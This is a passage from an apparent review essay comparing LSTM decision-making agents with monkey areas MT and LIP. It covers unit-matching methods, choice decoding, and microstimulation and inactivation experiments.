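| Step | m | a | u | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.24 | −2.83 |
| 6 (no motion) | 0 | 5 | 3.54 | −3.54 |

Unit u jumps when motion starts, ramps, then drops part of the way back when the motion stops. Its activity after ten samples would be 5.5 times its activity after one, so it would look like a leaky accumulator that keeps 86% of its total at each step. Unit v would fail the published LSTM rule, even though half of its variance could come from accumulated evidence, because the rule measures activity after one displacement, when m and a are equal and v is zero at every coherence.

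The number of MT-like and LIP-like units would therefore change completely even though the network's computation stayed the same. Counting them is informative about the computation only if there is a reason why each signal would have its own unit in the network.

### When single units are meaningful

A nonlinear activation function can provide such a reason, because the network applies it to each unit separately. Suppose every unit sets negative values to zero. With rightward motion, m and a in the table are never negative, so they survive. Unit v becomes zero at every step, and m and a can't be recovered from u alone. The network can no longer mix its signals freely and undo the mixing in the next layer. (It can still reorder its units, or double one unit's activity and halve the weights that read it.)

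The network could avoid the loss by adding a constant that keeps v from going below zero. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a brain does better with a code that needs no such constant, because every spike uses energy.

The total average squared activity can be much lower when each neuron carries one quantity. Suppose x and y are independent and each is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. With one quantity per neuron, the average squared activities of the two neurons add up to 1/3 + 1/3, or 0.67. If the neurons instead carry (x + y) / √2 and (x − y) / √2, the second can be as low as −0.71, so it needs an added constant of 0.71 to keep it from going negative. The constant adds 0.5 to the total, which becomes 1.17, or 75% more.

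Whittington and Dorrell say that neurons separate two quantities only if nearly all combinations of their values occur in the task, including extreme ones. Momentary and accumulated evidence don't clearly meet this condition, because the accumulated total includes the latest sample and strong motion tends to make both large.

It also applies only loosely to the Wispinski agents. An LSTM unit's output can be negative, and the tanh function hardly changes small values (it turns 0.1 into 0.0997), so units with low activity can mix signals almost freely. The training objective also doesn't penalize activity or large weights. However, each LSTM unit has its own forget gate, which makes some arrangements easier than others. A unit that carries a can keep its own memory and add to it. A unit that carries u would also need the previous value of v to update its memory, and that value can reach it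 only through the layer's weighted connections. This creates some pressure towards separate units but doesn't guarantee them.

### Four ways of comparing populations

The strictest comparison pairs each unit with one neuron and measures how well their activities correlate. If m and a are uncorrelated and equally variable, pairing them with u and v gives correlations of only 0.71, although both pairs carry the same information. One-to-one pairing also requires equal numbers of units and neurons. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that even two people can differ by a factor of two in the number of neurons in their neocortex.

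Soft matching allows unequal numbers of units and neurons by splitting the pairings. Each unit has an equal share of the total weight, as does each neuron, and the method distributes the weight to maximize the average correlation. Suppose the network has one unit for m and one for a, while the brain has one neuron for m and two for a. Each unit has half of the weight and each neuron a third, so the m unit has a sixth left over that must go to an a neuron. The score is 5/6, or about 0.83, even though both sides contain the same two signals. A recurrent layer that has only one task could score lower against LIP simply because most LIP neurons serve other functions.

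Linear regression predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of all the units. Ridge regression, a common version, also penalises large weights so that the fit generalises better. Neither is affected by how the network divides its signals among units. But with so many weights to adjust, a close fit can be too easy to get. The dots task has only 13 signed coherences (six in each direction and zero), so at any one moment a weighted sum of 128 LSTM units could probably fit a neuron's average responses exactly, even if the layer were untrained. The regression therefore has to predict responses on conditions or trials that the researcher left out of the fitting.

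Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between activity patterns instead. For every pair of conditions, the researcher measures how far apart the network's two patterns are, which gives 78 distances for 13 coherences. The researcher does the same for the neurons and correlates the two lists. RSA doesn't require matching units with neurons, but for the same reason it can't predict how any neuron will fire.

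The table starts from a network and a brain that each contain one m and one a, with the two signals uncorrelated. It shows whether the score stays perfect after a change to the network, assuming noise-free data, regression without a penalty and straight-line distances for RSA.

| Change to the network | Soft matching | Regression, network to neurons | Regression, neurons to network | RSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
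| Reorder the units | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace m and a with u and v | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply a by ten | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add a unit with an unrelated signal | No | Yes | No | No |

None of these methods can separate MT from LIP using average activity at a single moment. At any one moment, a perfect accumulator's average activity is a fixed multiple of a momentary unit's, and a common factor doesn't affect correlations, regression fits or correlations between distances. The comparison needs to cover several moments, preferably including some after the motion has changed or stopped.

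### Treating the network as another animal

How much freedom a comparison should allow is partly an empirical question. Thobani and colleagues propose first comparing animals with each other to find the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same set to compare the network with the brain. Under these mappings, a good model should predict an animal's responses about as well as a second animal does.

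They tried this first on image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. In the middle layers, linear regression predicted one network's activity from another's only moderately well. The activation function caused the mismatch. Its inputs were almost linearly related across networks, and the next layer's inputs were close to linearly related again. The function was softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which turns −2, 0 and 2 into 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. Predictions were much better when the mapping undid the function, applied a linear fit and then reapplied the function. A far more flexible seven-layer network used as the mapping was not substantially better.

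Soft matching was also worse at telling areas apart, even though it is stricter. The researchers scored each method with (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average mismatch between subjects within the same layer or area and b is the average mismatch between different layers or areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A very strict method might raise these to 0.7 and 0.9, which lowers the score to 0.22, because it makes even two examples of the same area look different.

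Soft matching was also the poorest predictor in recordings from 31 mice and in human brain scans. Allowing for an activation function improved on linear regression in the mice but made no noticeable difference in the human scans, perhaps because each scan measurement combines the activity of many neurons. The right set of mappings may therefore depend on the kind of recording, and a value for MT or LIP would have to come from monkey recordings.

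The proposal also includes prediction in both directions. Regression from network to brain can't detect signals in the network that the brain lacks, as the last row of the table shows. In one comparison with human brain scans, it barely distinguished several models of the visual system, while regression from brain to network separated them clearly. Regression from brain to network needs careful interpretation in LIP because a probe records at most a few hundred neurons, so a failure to predict an LSTM unit could mean that the probe missed the relevant cells.

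The ten Wispinski agents would be convenient to compare first, since they differ only in their random starting point. If one agent's LSTM units can't be paired one-to-one with another's, there is little reason to expect such pairs between an agent's units and a monkey's neurons. If they can be, the axes are more meaningful than the tanh function alone would suggest.

### Decoding changes of mind

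Wispinski and colleagues did analyse the LSTM layer as a whole in one respect. They trained a decoder to predict an agent's choice from all 128 units, using logistic regression:

DV = log(P(right) / P(left)) = β₀ + β₁r₁ + … + β₁₂₈r₁₂₈

Here r₁ to r₁₂₈ are the units' activities, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the β values are the fitted weights. The decision variable, DV, is positive when the decoder predicts a rightward choice. The researchers fitted the weights only at the step when the agent answered, then applied them to every earlier step. If the DV was strongly positive or negative and the agent then chose the opposite side, they counted a change of mind.

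They set the dividing line at a DV of 2.2, the average when the motion started, rather than at the more obvious 0. The agent had seen no evidence at that moment, yet a DV of 2.2 means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of right. This looks like a side effect of using the decoder at a time it wasn't trained for, and moving the line is a reasonable correction. They also required the DV to go at least 10 units past the line and stay there for at least four steps, or 22 milliseconds. An agent that finally chose left therefore had to reach a DV of at least 12.2 first.

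Taken literally, a DV of 12.2 means odds of about 200,000 to 1, which can't be the agent's confidence in a decision it then reversed. A decoder's weights become very large when it can separate the two choices almost perfectly, as it should be able to at the moment of the answer. The size of the DV is therefore useful for comparing moments, but not for measuring the agent's certainty.

The representative agent changed its mind more often when the motion was weaker. Changes from the wrong answer to the right one also outnumbered changes from right to wrong, by far more than chance would explain. Similar decoders applied to monkeys had given both results. Wispinski and colleagues report that the findings extend to their other agents and hold for most of the cut-offs they tried. (Some of the monkey studies that inspired the method recorded from prefrontal, premotor or motor cortex, so the likeness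 isn't specific to LIP.)

Neither result requires accumulation. Suppose again that an extrema detector has thresholds at ±2 and its samples have a standard deviation of 1. A decoder reads only the latest sample, and a change of mind means that some earlier sample was at least 1 unit towards the side the observer didn't choose.

| Mean of each sample | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
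| 0.5 | 42% of trials | 7% of trials |
| 1 | 12% of trials | 1% of trials |

This observer has no running total to revise, but its "changes of mind" are more common on hard trials and mostly end in the right answer. Requiring a change to last four steps excludes only some of the agent's brief fluctuations. Running the same decoder on the agents without recurrence would show how much of the pattern depends on memory.

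A decoder also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. If two units carry the same total but the actor receives input from only one, logistic regression may still give them equal weights. The researcher would have to intervene on each unit to find out which one the actor uses. In an artificial network, though, the researcher doesn't have to guess at a readout, because the ratio of the actor's probabilities for "left" and "right" gives the preference the network computes at every step.

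Changes of mind are visible in the behaviour of the agents that move an arm, because the fingertip sets off towards one target and ends at the other. Corrections again outnumbered errors, but only narrowly (p = 0.048 in a one-sided test over ten agents).

### Different networks, similar scores

Even a good population score may be weak evidence about mechanism. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that networks with very different architectures and training match neural data about equally well, especially when the mapping is flexible. Bosch and colleagues think that systems grow alike where they face similar constraints, such as similar inputs and goals, and differ elsewhere. Some other researchers conclude that all capable systems converge on one best representation of the world. Bosch and colleagues also note that models rarely predict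 brain activity as well as the agreement between people would allow.

On that view, ramps in the digit network, in the networks of Song et al. and in the Wispinski agents could all arise because their tasks require judging noisy evidence over time. A researcher could then learn about the task from the ramp, but not which of these networks is most like a monkey. Choosing between them would require measurements that differ from one network to another.

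Networks can also compute the same function in different ways internally. A chain of two linear units that multiplies its input by 6 can have weights of 2 and 3, or of 6 and 1, and its output will be the same. With more units, the choices include every rotation of the axes. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge this problem but argue that penalties, such as one on large weights, remove much of the freedom. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 13 for weights of 2 and 3, and 37 for 6 and 1. It is smallest when the two weights are equal, at about 2.45 each.

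They also give an example in which costs affect the strategy itself. A network has to sort four points into two classes that no straight line can separate in two dimensions, but that are separated by a gap in a third. The network uses the third dimension and needs only two hidden units when the gap is wide, but uses four, one for each point, when it is narrow. The tuning of individual units shows clearly which strategy the network has learned, while population methods can miss such differences. For example, grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, are plainly different from place cells, but common ways of reducing their population activity to a few dimensions make them look very similar.

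This is a strong reason not to give up on single units, though Whittington and Dorrell say that their general thesis is far from proven. Most of their examples come from the hippocampal region and prefrontal cortex. LIP seems a harder case, because many neurons in the reward experiment combined coherence and reward even though the two were varied independently, which should favour separate neurons. This would make sense if LIP neurons represent how worthwhile a particular eye movement is, since both the motion and the juice bear on that. The variable that a cell represents most simply may not be one that the experimenters controlled.

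A researcher could test this argument by retraining the agents with non-negative recurrent units and a penalty on activity, then checking whether separate units represent momentary and accumulated evidence more often than they do now.

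## Testing for a shared mechanism by intervening

A neuron's activity can closely track the accumulated evidence without influencing the decision. The neuron may receive a copy of a total that other neurons hold, or a signal that the animal has already decided. Recordings alone can't easily separate these possibilities, so neuroscientists also perturb neurons, by stimulating or silencing them, and measure how the animal's choices change. If a network works like the brain, corresponding perturbations should change its behaviour in similar ways.

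Even a neuron's apparent preference for a stimulus can come from the animal's decision. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, describe two hypothetical neurons. One responds only to rightward motion, and the other receives only a signal that the animal has chosen "right". Because the animal usually chooses correctly, both neurons fire more when the motion is rightward, and their tuning curves look alike.

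Zaidel and colleagues recorded from two areas that respond to self-motion, VIP and MSTd, while monkeys judged whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. The tuning curves were similar in the two areas, but when they separated the effects of stimulus and choice, VIP activity depended mainly on the choice and MSTd activity mainly on the stimulus. Other experiments had shown that silencing MSTd changed the monkeys' thresholds, while silencing VIP had no effect on them.

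In the Wispinski agents, the MT-like units receive no input from later layers, so a decision can't feed back to them. The LSTM units receive one another's outputs, so one unit's activity could ramp merely because that of others does.

### Stimulating MT and LIP

MT neurons with similar preferred directions lie close together, so a weak electric current can excite a group that favours one direction. Salzman and colleagues showed in the early 1990s that stimulating such a group makes monkeys choose its preferred direction more often. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) concluded partly from this result that judgements of motion rely heavily on MT.

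Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) repeated the experiment with the reaction-time version of the task, stimulating MT on half of the trials from the start of the motion until the monkey moved its eyes. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) did the same in LIP. They chose 24 sites where the neurons kept firing through the delay of an eye-movement task, and put one choice target in the stimulated neurons' response field.

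Both groups expressed the effect of stimulation as an equivalent change in coherence. For choices, they fitted this function:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂I

Here P is the probability of choosing the direction or target that the stimulated neurons favour, C is the coherence towards it, and I is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the others. Stimulation shifts choices as much as β₂ / β₁ extra points of coherence would. For example, if β₁ is 0.15 per point and β₂ is 0.30, the shift is equivalent to two points. A similar calculation using straight-line fits gives the equivalent for response times.

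| Stimulated area | Shift in choices (points of coherence) | Shift in response times (points of coherence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT, monkey B | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| MT, monkey N | 27.7 | 17.4 |
| LIP, monkey B | 2.1 | 4.3 for the favoured target, 7.7 for the other |
| LIP, monkey S | 1.0 | 1.7 for the favoured target, 1.6 for the other |

The MT rows cover only the 15 of 20 sites where stimulation clearly affected choices, so they overstate the typical effect. But Hanks and colleagues included every MT site in their own comparison and still found a large difference. Among sites with similar effects on response time, MT stimulation shifted choices by 11.1 points on average and LIP stimulation by 1.6.

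In the MT experiment, the monkeys still chose the direction opposite to the one the stimulated neurons preferred on about a third of stimulated trials. Stimulation slowed these choices by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other, so the extra MT activity affected the decision even when it did not change the outcome. Ditterich and colleagues concluded that the brain accumulates the difference between MT neurons with opposite preferences, so activity in one group counts as evidence against the other direction.

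The slowing also occurred on error trials, which the simplest drift-diffusion model does not predict. Suppose weak motion favours the preferred direction and the monkey wrongly chooses the other one. Stimulation strengthens the net evidence, and in a model with fixed bounds, stronger evidence speeds up errors as much as correct choices. But the monkeys' errors of this kind were 45 milliseconds slower with stimulation. A network compared with these data should therefore match the error times too.

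LIP stimulation might have affected the eye movement rather than the decision. To check this, Hanks and colleagues mixed in trials with a single target and no decision to make. Stimulation never triggered an eye movement on these trials, and it changed the average response time by less than 2 milliseconds. They could not rule out that the current also travelled backwards along incoming fibres and excited other areas.

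### Adding to the evidence or to the total

The difference between the two areas makes sense if MT holds the momentary evidence and LIP the accumulated evidence. Extra momentary evidence accumulates throughout the trial, while an offset to the total is added only once. The table shows how each change affects the drift-diffusion model, using the values of k and B that fit the data from Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys. I is no longer needed. The first change adds 3.6 points of coherence throughout the trial, and the second starts the total 17% of the way to one bound.

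| Change to the model | Choices of the favoured target at 0% coherence | Correct choices of the favoured target at 12.8% | Correct choices of the other target at 12.8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 671 ms | 671 ms |
| More momentary evidence | 66% | 53 ms faster | 59 ms slower |
| Offset to the total | 58.5% | 54 ms faster | 48 ms slower |

Extra coherence and an offset speed up choices of the favoured target equally, but the offset has only about half as much effect on which target the model chooses. Hanks and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted a diffusion model to data from monkey B, the animal with data from both areas. MT stimulation was best fitted by 9.3 extra points of coherence and almost no offset. LIP stimulation was best fitted by an offset of 16.9% of the distance to the bound and almost no extra coherence. In monkey S, the LIP offset was 4.7%.

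They also roughly predicted the size of the LIP effect. A 10-point change in coherence alters an average MT neuron's firing rate by about 5 spikes per second. In monkey B, the firing rate of LIP neurons rose from 42 to 69 spikes per second during a decision, so an extra 5 would be 18.5% of that rise. This is close to the fitted value, although nobody knows whether the current had the same effect on firing in both areas.

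The offset fits less well with the idea that the stimulated LIP neurons accumulate the evidence. The current stayed on throughout the motion, so if these neurons were accumulating their input, the current's effect should have grown over time. Perhaps LIP neurons reflect a total held by other cells, or perhaps the current reached too few cells for their extra spikes to affect the feedback loops that maintain the total. The experiment supports a role for LIP in the decision more strongly than it supports accumulation inside LIP.

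### Silencing MT and LIP

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested whether MT and LIP are each necessary for the decision. They first recorded from both areas while monkeys watched about a second of motion. The MT responses were steady and the LIP responses ramped, as in the classic experiments. LIP activity also predicted the monkeys' choices much better, with an average choice probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 in MT. A choice probability of 0.5 means that a neuron's firing carries no information about the choice when the stimulus is the same.

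They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, where they had found the most typical cells. They estimated that it silenced a sphere about 2.5 millimetres in radius, and nearby electrodes confirmed the effect in every session.

Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% on average over six sessions. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so drowsiness or inattention does not explain the loss. Silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant, and did not bias choices towards either target. If the test used the same percentages, the reported t value gives a plausible range from about a 2% gain to a 9% loss. LIP may therefore make a small contribution, but not one as large as MT's.

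The drug did have an effect in LIP. In a task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9 percentage points less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. In six sessions, Katz and colleagues also put both targets on the affected side, so that LIP in the other hemisphere could help less, and again saw no clear impairment. The monkeys also didn't start to rely more on early or late motion, as they might have if their accumulation had become leakier.

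So the monkeys could apparently do without LIP, even though its neurons best predicted the choice. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals may come from feedback or from extensive training. They don't rule out that LIP contributes alongside other areas that can support the decision without it.

### Two replies

Katz and colleagues had silenced the neurons that represented a choice target, and they suggested that placing the motion itself in the silenced part of the visual field might reveal more. In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman examined the distinction between judging an image and planning a movement. Their monkeys looked at a green spot to report one direction of motion and a red spot to report the opposite direction. According to UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, silencing LIP with a drug impaired these decisions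 until the drug wore off. Zhou and Freedman concluded that LIP contributes more to making sense of the image than to choosing the action.

If they are right, the usual comparison between networks and LIP may focus on the wrong neurons. The familiar ramps come from neurons with a target in their response fields, and those neurons would matter less for the decision than neurons that respond to the dots.

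*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) offers a different explanation. The team mapped the part of LIP whose neurons kept firing while a monkey planned an eye movement, then silenced as much of it as they could in one hemisphere. The silenced volume was about 1.5 times as large as in the two earlier studies. They used muscimol to silence the area in three monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give LIP neurons a receptor through which another drug could suppress them. Two of the monkeys judged random dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

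All four monkeys became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. Early in the affected sessions, they were right about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80–100% when the other one was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone after 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Averaging over whole sessions, or over many sessions, could therefore miss most of the effect.

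The analysis of how the bias faded within sessions includes only sessions with a significant bias in the first 100 trials. Some of those biases were probably large by chance and would have shrunk anyway, so the analysis may exaggerate how much the monkeys recovered. But chance can't easily explain the steady decline over hundreds of trials or the trend across sessions. Two of the monkeys still preferred food on the unaffected side when tested afterwards, so the recovery seems to have been specific to the task.

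Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display may have discouraged the monkeys from integrating evidence over time. This is less convincing, since the LIP neurons ramped with that display and Katz and colleagues found no impairment with ordinary moving dots either. The smaller silenced volume is a better explanation, because neighbouring LIP neurons could have taken over quickly.

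Brain scans provide independent support for compensation. In *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, silencing LIP raised activity in connected areas of both hemispheres. Compensation also occurs outside LIP. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, researchers used light to silence small groups of MT neurons, which biased the monkeys' choices and confidence, but the effect faded during each session, and there was little effect when the motion lasted longer than 350 milliseconds.

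### Matching an area that may not be necessary

Jeurissen and colleagues point out that a brain area can cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. This is probably the best reading of the LIP evidence so far. Stimulating LIP biases choices, and so does silencing much of it, at least at first. LIP therefore seems to have some influence on choices, but monkeys can soon perform the task with much of it silenced.

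The LSTM layer of the Wispinski agents differs because no other layer can hold a running total. Silencing all of it would remove the only memory of earlier motion, however its units responded. The layer's activity might therefore resemble LIP's even if its causal role matches that of a whole system that includes LIP, the frontal eye field and other areas. A network with two parallel recurrent layers would model the dispute better. Silencing one layer might bias the network's choices at first, and further training could show whether the other takes over.

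A resemblance to LIP is still informative about what the network represents, but it would be weaker evidence about where the computation happens. Silencing the entire LSTM layer would not add to that evidence, because the architecture guarantees an impairment.

### Silencing units in a trained agent

A more informative experiment compares units within the layer. Under the published rule, about 93 of the 128 LSTM units are LIP-like, which leaves only 35 as controls. A researcher could instead silence the 20 units with the clearest accumulation over many samples and compare the effect with that of silencing many random sets of 20 from the rest. The control sets should have similar variance and similar outgoing weights, because silencing a unit that barely affects the next layer would have little effect whatever the unit represents.

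Silencing a neuron stops its spikes, but setting an LSTM unit's output to zero does not necessarily make the unit inactive. If its output is normally 0.6 when there is no evidence, a zero sends the next layer a strong and unusual signal. It is safer to replace the output at each step with the unit's average at that step on trials with no coherent motion. This removes the unit's information about the evidence but keeps its typical activity.

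Each LSTM unit sends its output both to the next layer and back into the recurrent layer. A researcher can replace the output on one route at a time, which is close to impossible in a brain. If replacing only what returns to the recurrent layer impairs accumulation, other units depend on that output to keep the running total of evidence. If replacing only what goes to the next layer biases the answers, the later layers use that output to choose. If a unit's activity ramps but replacing its output on either route has no effect, the unit only reflects a total that other units hold.

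The choice of units also determines which monkey experiment is comparable. Each hemisphere's LIP mostly represents targets on the opposite side, so silencing one hemisphere mainly removes neurons that favour one answer. The closest counterpart in the network is to silence only the accumulating units that favour "right", which should bias the agent towards "left". Silencing both groups should make the agent less sensitive to motion, an effect that Jeurissen and colleagues saw only inconsistently after silencing one hemisphere.

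The agent's weights stay frozen during testing, so it can't relearn the task once its units are silenced. It is therefore most comparable to a monkey in the first trials of the first session. To study compensation, the researcher could resume training with the units still silenced and measure how quickly the bias disappears.

Wispinski and colleagues' agents without recurrence learned the task without a memory, so they can't replace this experiment or show what a trained recurrent agent relies on. Cutting the recurrent connections and blocking the memory of a trained agent could have a very different effect. If its later layers trigger an answer only when the total reaches ten samples' worth of evidence, and each LSTM unit now carries only the latest sample, the agent might never answer.

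### Adding input to units

To mimic electrical stimulation, the researcher adds a fixed amount to the activity of the units that favour one answer, from motion onset until the agent responds. As in the pulse test, the agent sees the same dots with and without the change.

The effect of an added input depends heavily on where it enters the unit. Adding 0.02 to a unit's output on its way to the next layer produces a constant offset of 0.02, whereas adding 0.02 to its internal memory at every step produces an offset that grows. After 30 steps, the memory has gained 0.6 if the unit retains everything, and 0.19 if it retains 90% at each step. Perturbing the output should therefore resemble an offset to the accumulated evidence, and perturbing the memory should resemble extra motion.

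The absolute size of the effect means little, since the researcher chooses how much to add. The ratio of the shift in response times to the shift in choices, both measured in equivalent coherence, is easier to compare with the monkey data. In monkey B, this ratio was 0.85 for MT stimulation. For LIP stimulation, it was 2.0 for one target and 3.7 for the other in monkey B, and about 1.6 to 1.7 in monkey S. Adding input to MT-like units that favour "right" should therefore give a ratio near 1. If the LSTM units hold the running total of evidence, adding to their outputs should give a higher ratio.

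A match in these ratios would be better evidence for a shared mechanism than another similar ramp, because a unit can't produce the match without influencing behaviour. It still wouldn't identify LIP in particular. The superior colliculus responds differently to silencing. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, silencing part of it had the same effect as raising the threshold for one target by 31.9% and leaving the other threshold unchanged. If perturbing the agent's actor layer produced that pattern and perturbing the LSTM layer did not, there would be a stronger case for matching the actor layer to the superior colliculus and the LSTM layer to LIP.

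Researchers could also silence some units and record the remaining ones. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* takes this approach in monkeys, comparing choice-related signals in MT before and after silencing the local neurons to separate causal signals from the rest. If an LSTM unit in an agent still carries a choice signal after the signal's supposed source is silenced, the signal must come from somewhere else.

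### Virtual stimulation in a hand-built model

In their hand-built spiking model, Su and colleagues injected a steady current of up to 40 picoamperes into the MT neurons that prefer leftward motion. The model chose "left" more often, and its decisions became faster for leftward motion and slower for rightward motion. Stimulating the rightward group had the opposite effect. This agrees with the results of MT stimulation in monkeys, although the model's wiring makes the direction of the effect almost inevitable.

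Stimulating both MT groups at once made the model's decisions much faster but its choices less sensitive to the motion. In monkey N, stimulation made decisions slightly faster than the strength of the net evidence could explain. Ditterich and colleagues had suggested that the current might also have excited neurons with the opposite preference, which would add noise and bring the running total of evidence to a threshold sooner.

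Su and colleagues then stimulated all the excitatory neurons in the model's LIP and found no effect on sensitivity or decision time. This resembles Katz and colleagues' result, but it doesn't mean that the model can do without its LIP stage, because the current went equally to the groups for "left" and "right" and so favoured neither. The inhibitory neurons that both groups excite may have cancelled any remaining effect. Hanks and colleagues stimulated neurons that favoured one target, so the matching experiment would stimulate only one of the model's LIP groups. The matching test of necessity would silence one group.

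### Changing the task

Another way to intervene is to change the animal's task rather than manipulate its neurons directly. If a network and LIP share a mechanism, a new task should reorganise their activity in similar ways.

The simplest intervention is to move the display. Shushruth and colleagues reported in 2018 that LIP neurons tracked the accumulating evidence when a choice target was in their response field, but not when the dots were in it. The Wispinski agents can't reproduce this contrast because their units have no response fields. Moving the dots should make almost no difference to an LSTM unit. Testing for the contrast would require an agent that receives the targets as visual input and keeps track of where things are.

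In *Sequential sampling from memory underlies action selection during abstract decision-making*, Shushruth and Shadlen hid the targets until the motion had ended. Each direction of motion was paired with a colour, and the coloured targets then appeared in unpredictable places. The natural strategy is to decide on a colour while watching the dots and look for it afterwards. During the motion, LIP activity depended only weakly on motion strength in one monkey and not at all in the other. Once the targets appeared, firing in the 60 recorded neurons began to ramp up, and it rose faster after stronger motion.

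The monkeys' behaviour suggests that they were still deciding at that point. One monkey took about 150 to 175 milliseconds longer to choose a target after the weakest motion than after the strongest, although the colours were always easy to tell apart. The other answered quickly and did poorly until the researchers made it wait after the targets appeared. Its threshold then fell from about 20% coherence to 11%, although it saw no additional motion. Shushruth and Shadlen conclude that both monkeys stored the evidence and added it up later, when they could connect it to an eye movement.

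In the experiment Huk and Meister describe, some LIP neurons did carry decision signals before the monkeys knew where to look, so the delay may depend on the task or on how the monkeys learned it.

When an agent has two fixed answers, each direction of motion always requires the same one, so its LSTM units should accumulate evidence while the dots are moving. They would probably still do so if researchers retrained the agent with hidden coloured targets, because one running total is easier to store than a whole sequence of samples. A long delay that depended on the strength of the earlier motion would be surprising in an agent, and would be a more specific similarity to these monkeys than a ramp in unit activity.

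When a monkey shifts its gaze partway through a decision, LIP neurons can pass on a partial total of the evidence, not just a completed choice. In one version of So and Shadlen's experiment, the monkey had to combine two 80-millisecond pulses of motion, one before and one after an eye movement. The activity of the neurons that took over after the eye movement already reflected the strength of the first pulse, and the second pulse then added to that activity.

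When the two answers are fixed, the running total of motion evidence should not need to move between units. If a researcher showed an agent two five-frame pulses of motion with 0% coherence in between, the same LSTM units should carry the total throughout. A real test would use an agent that can move its gaze and whose actions are eye movements relative to that gaze. If its units represent particular actions, as LIP neurons seem to, the total should pass from one set of units to another when the gaze shifts. If the total stays in the same units, they represent the direction of motion more abstractly.

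The task can also separate when the monkey decides from what it decides. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, monkeys made one eye movement to stop the motion and a later one to report its direction. The LIP signals for stopping and for direction were largely separate but not independent. A single drift-diffusion model explained both the timing and the choices. From 200 to 300 milliseconds after motion onset, chance fluctuations in the direction signal increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the stopping signal.

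An agent that can only answer "left" or "right" uses the same action to decide when to answer and which answer to give, so one running total of evidence should predict both. Adding a separate "stop" action would probably create a second signal in the LSTM layer. That alone would be weak evidence that the network resembles LIP, because stopping depends on the size of the total and the choice depends on its sign. If rightward and leftward trials are equally common and otherwise alike, the size and sign are uncorrelated, and a network has to represent them differently to do the task.

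It would be better to test the link between the two signals. A researcher could add a small input to the units that carry the direction, early in the trial, and see whether the agent stops sooner when the input agrees with the motion and later when it doesn't. In monkeys, the evidence for such a link is a correlation between recorded neurons, so the experiment on the agent would also provide a prediction that researchers could check by stimulating LIP.
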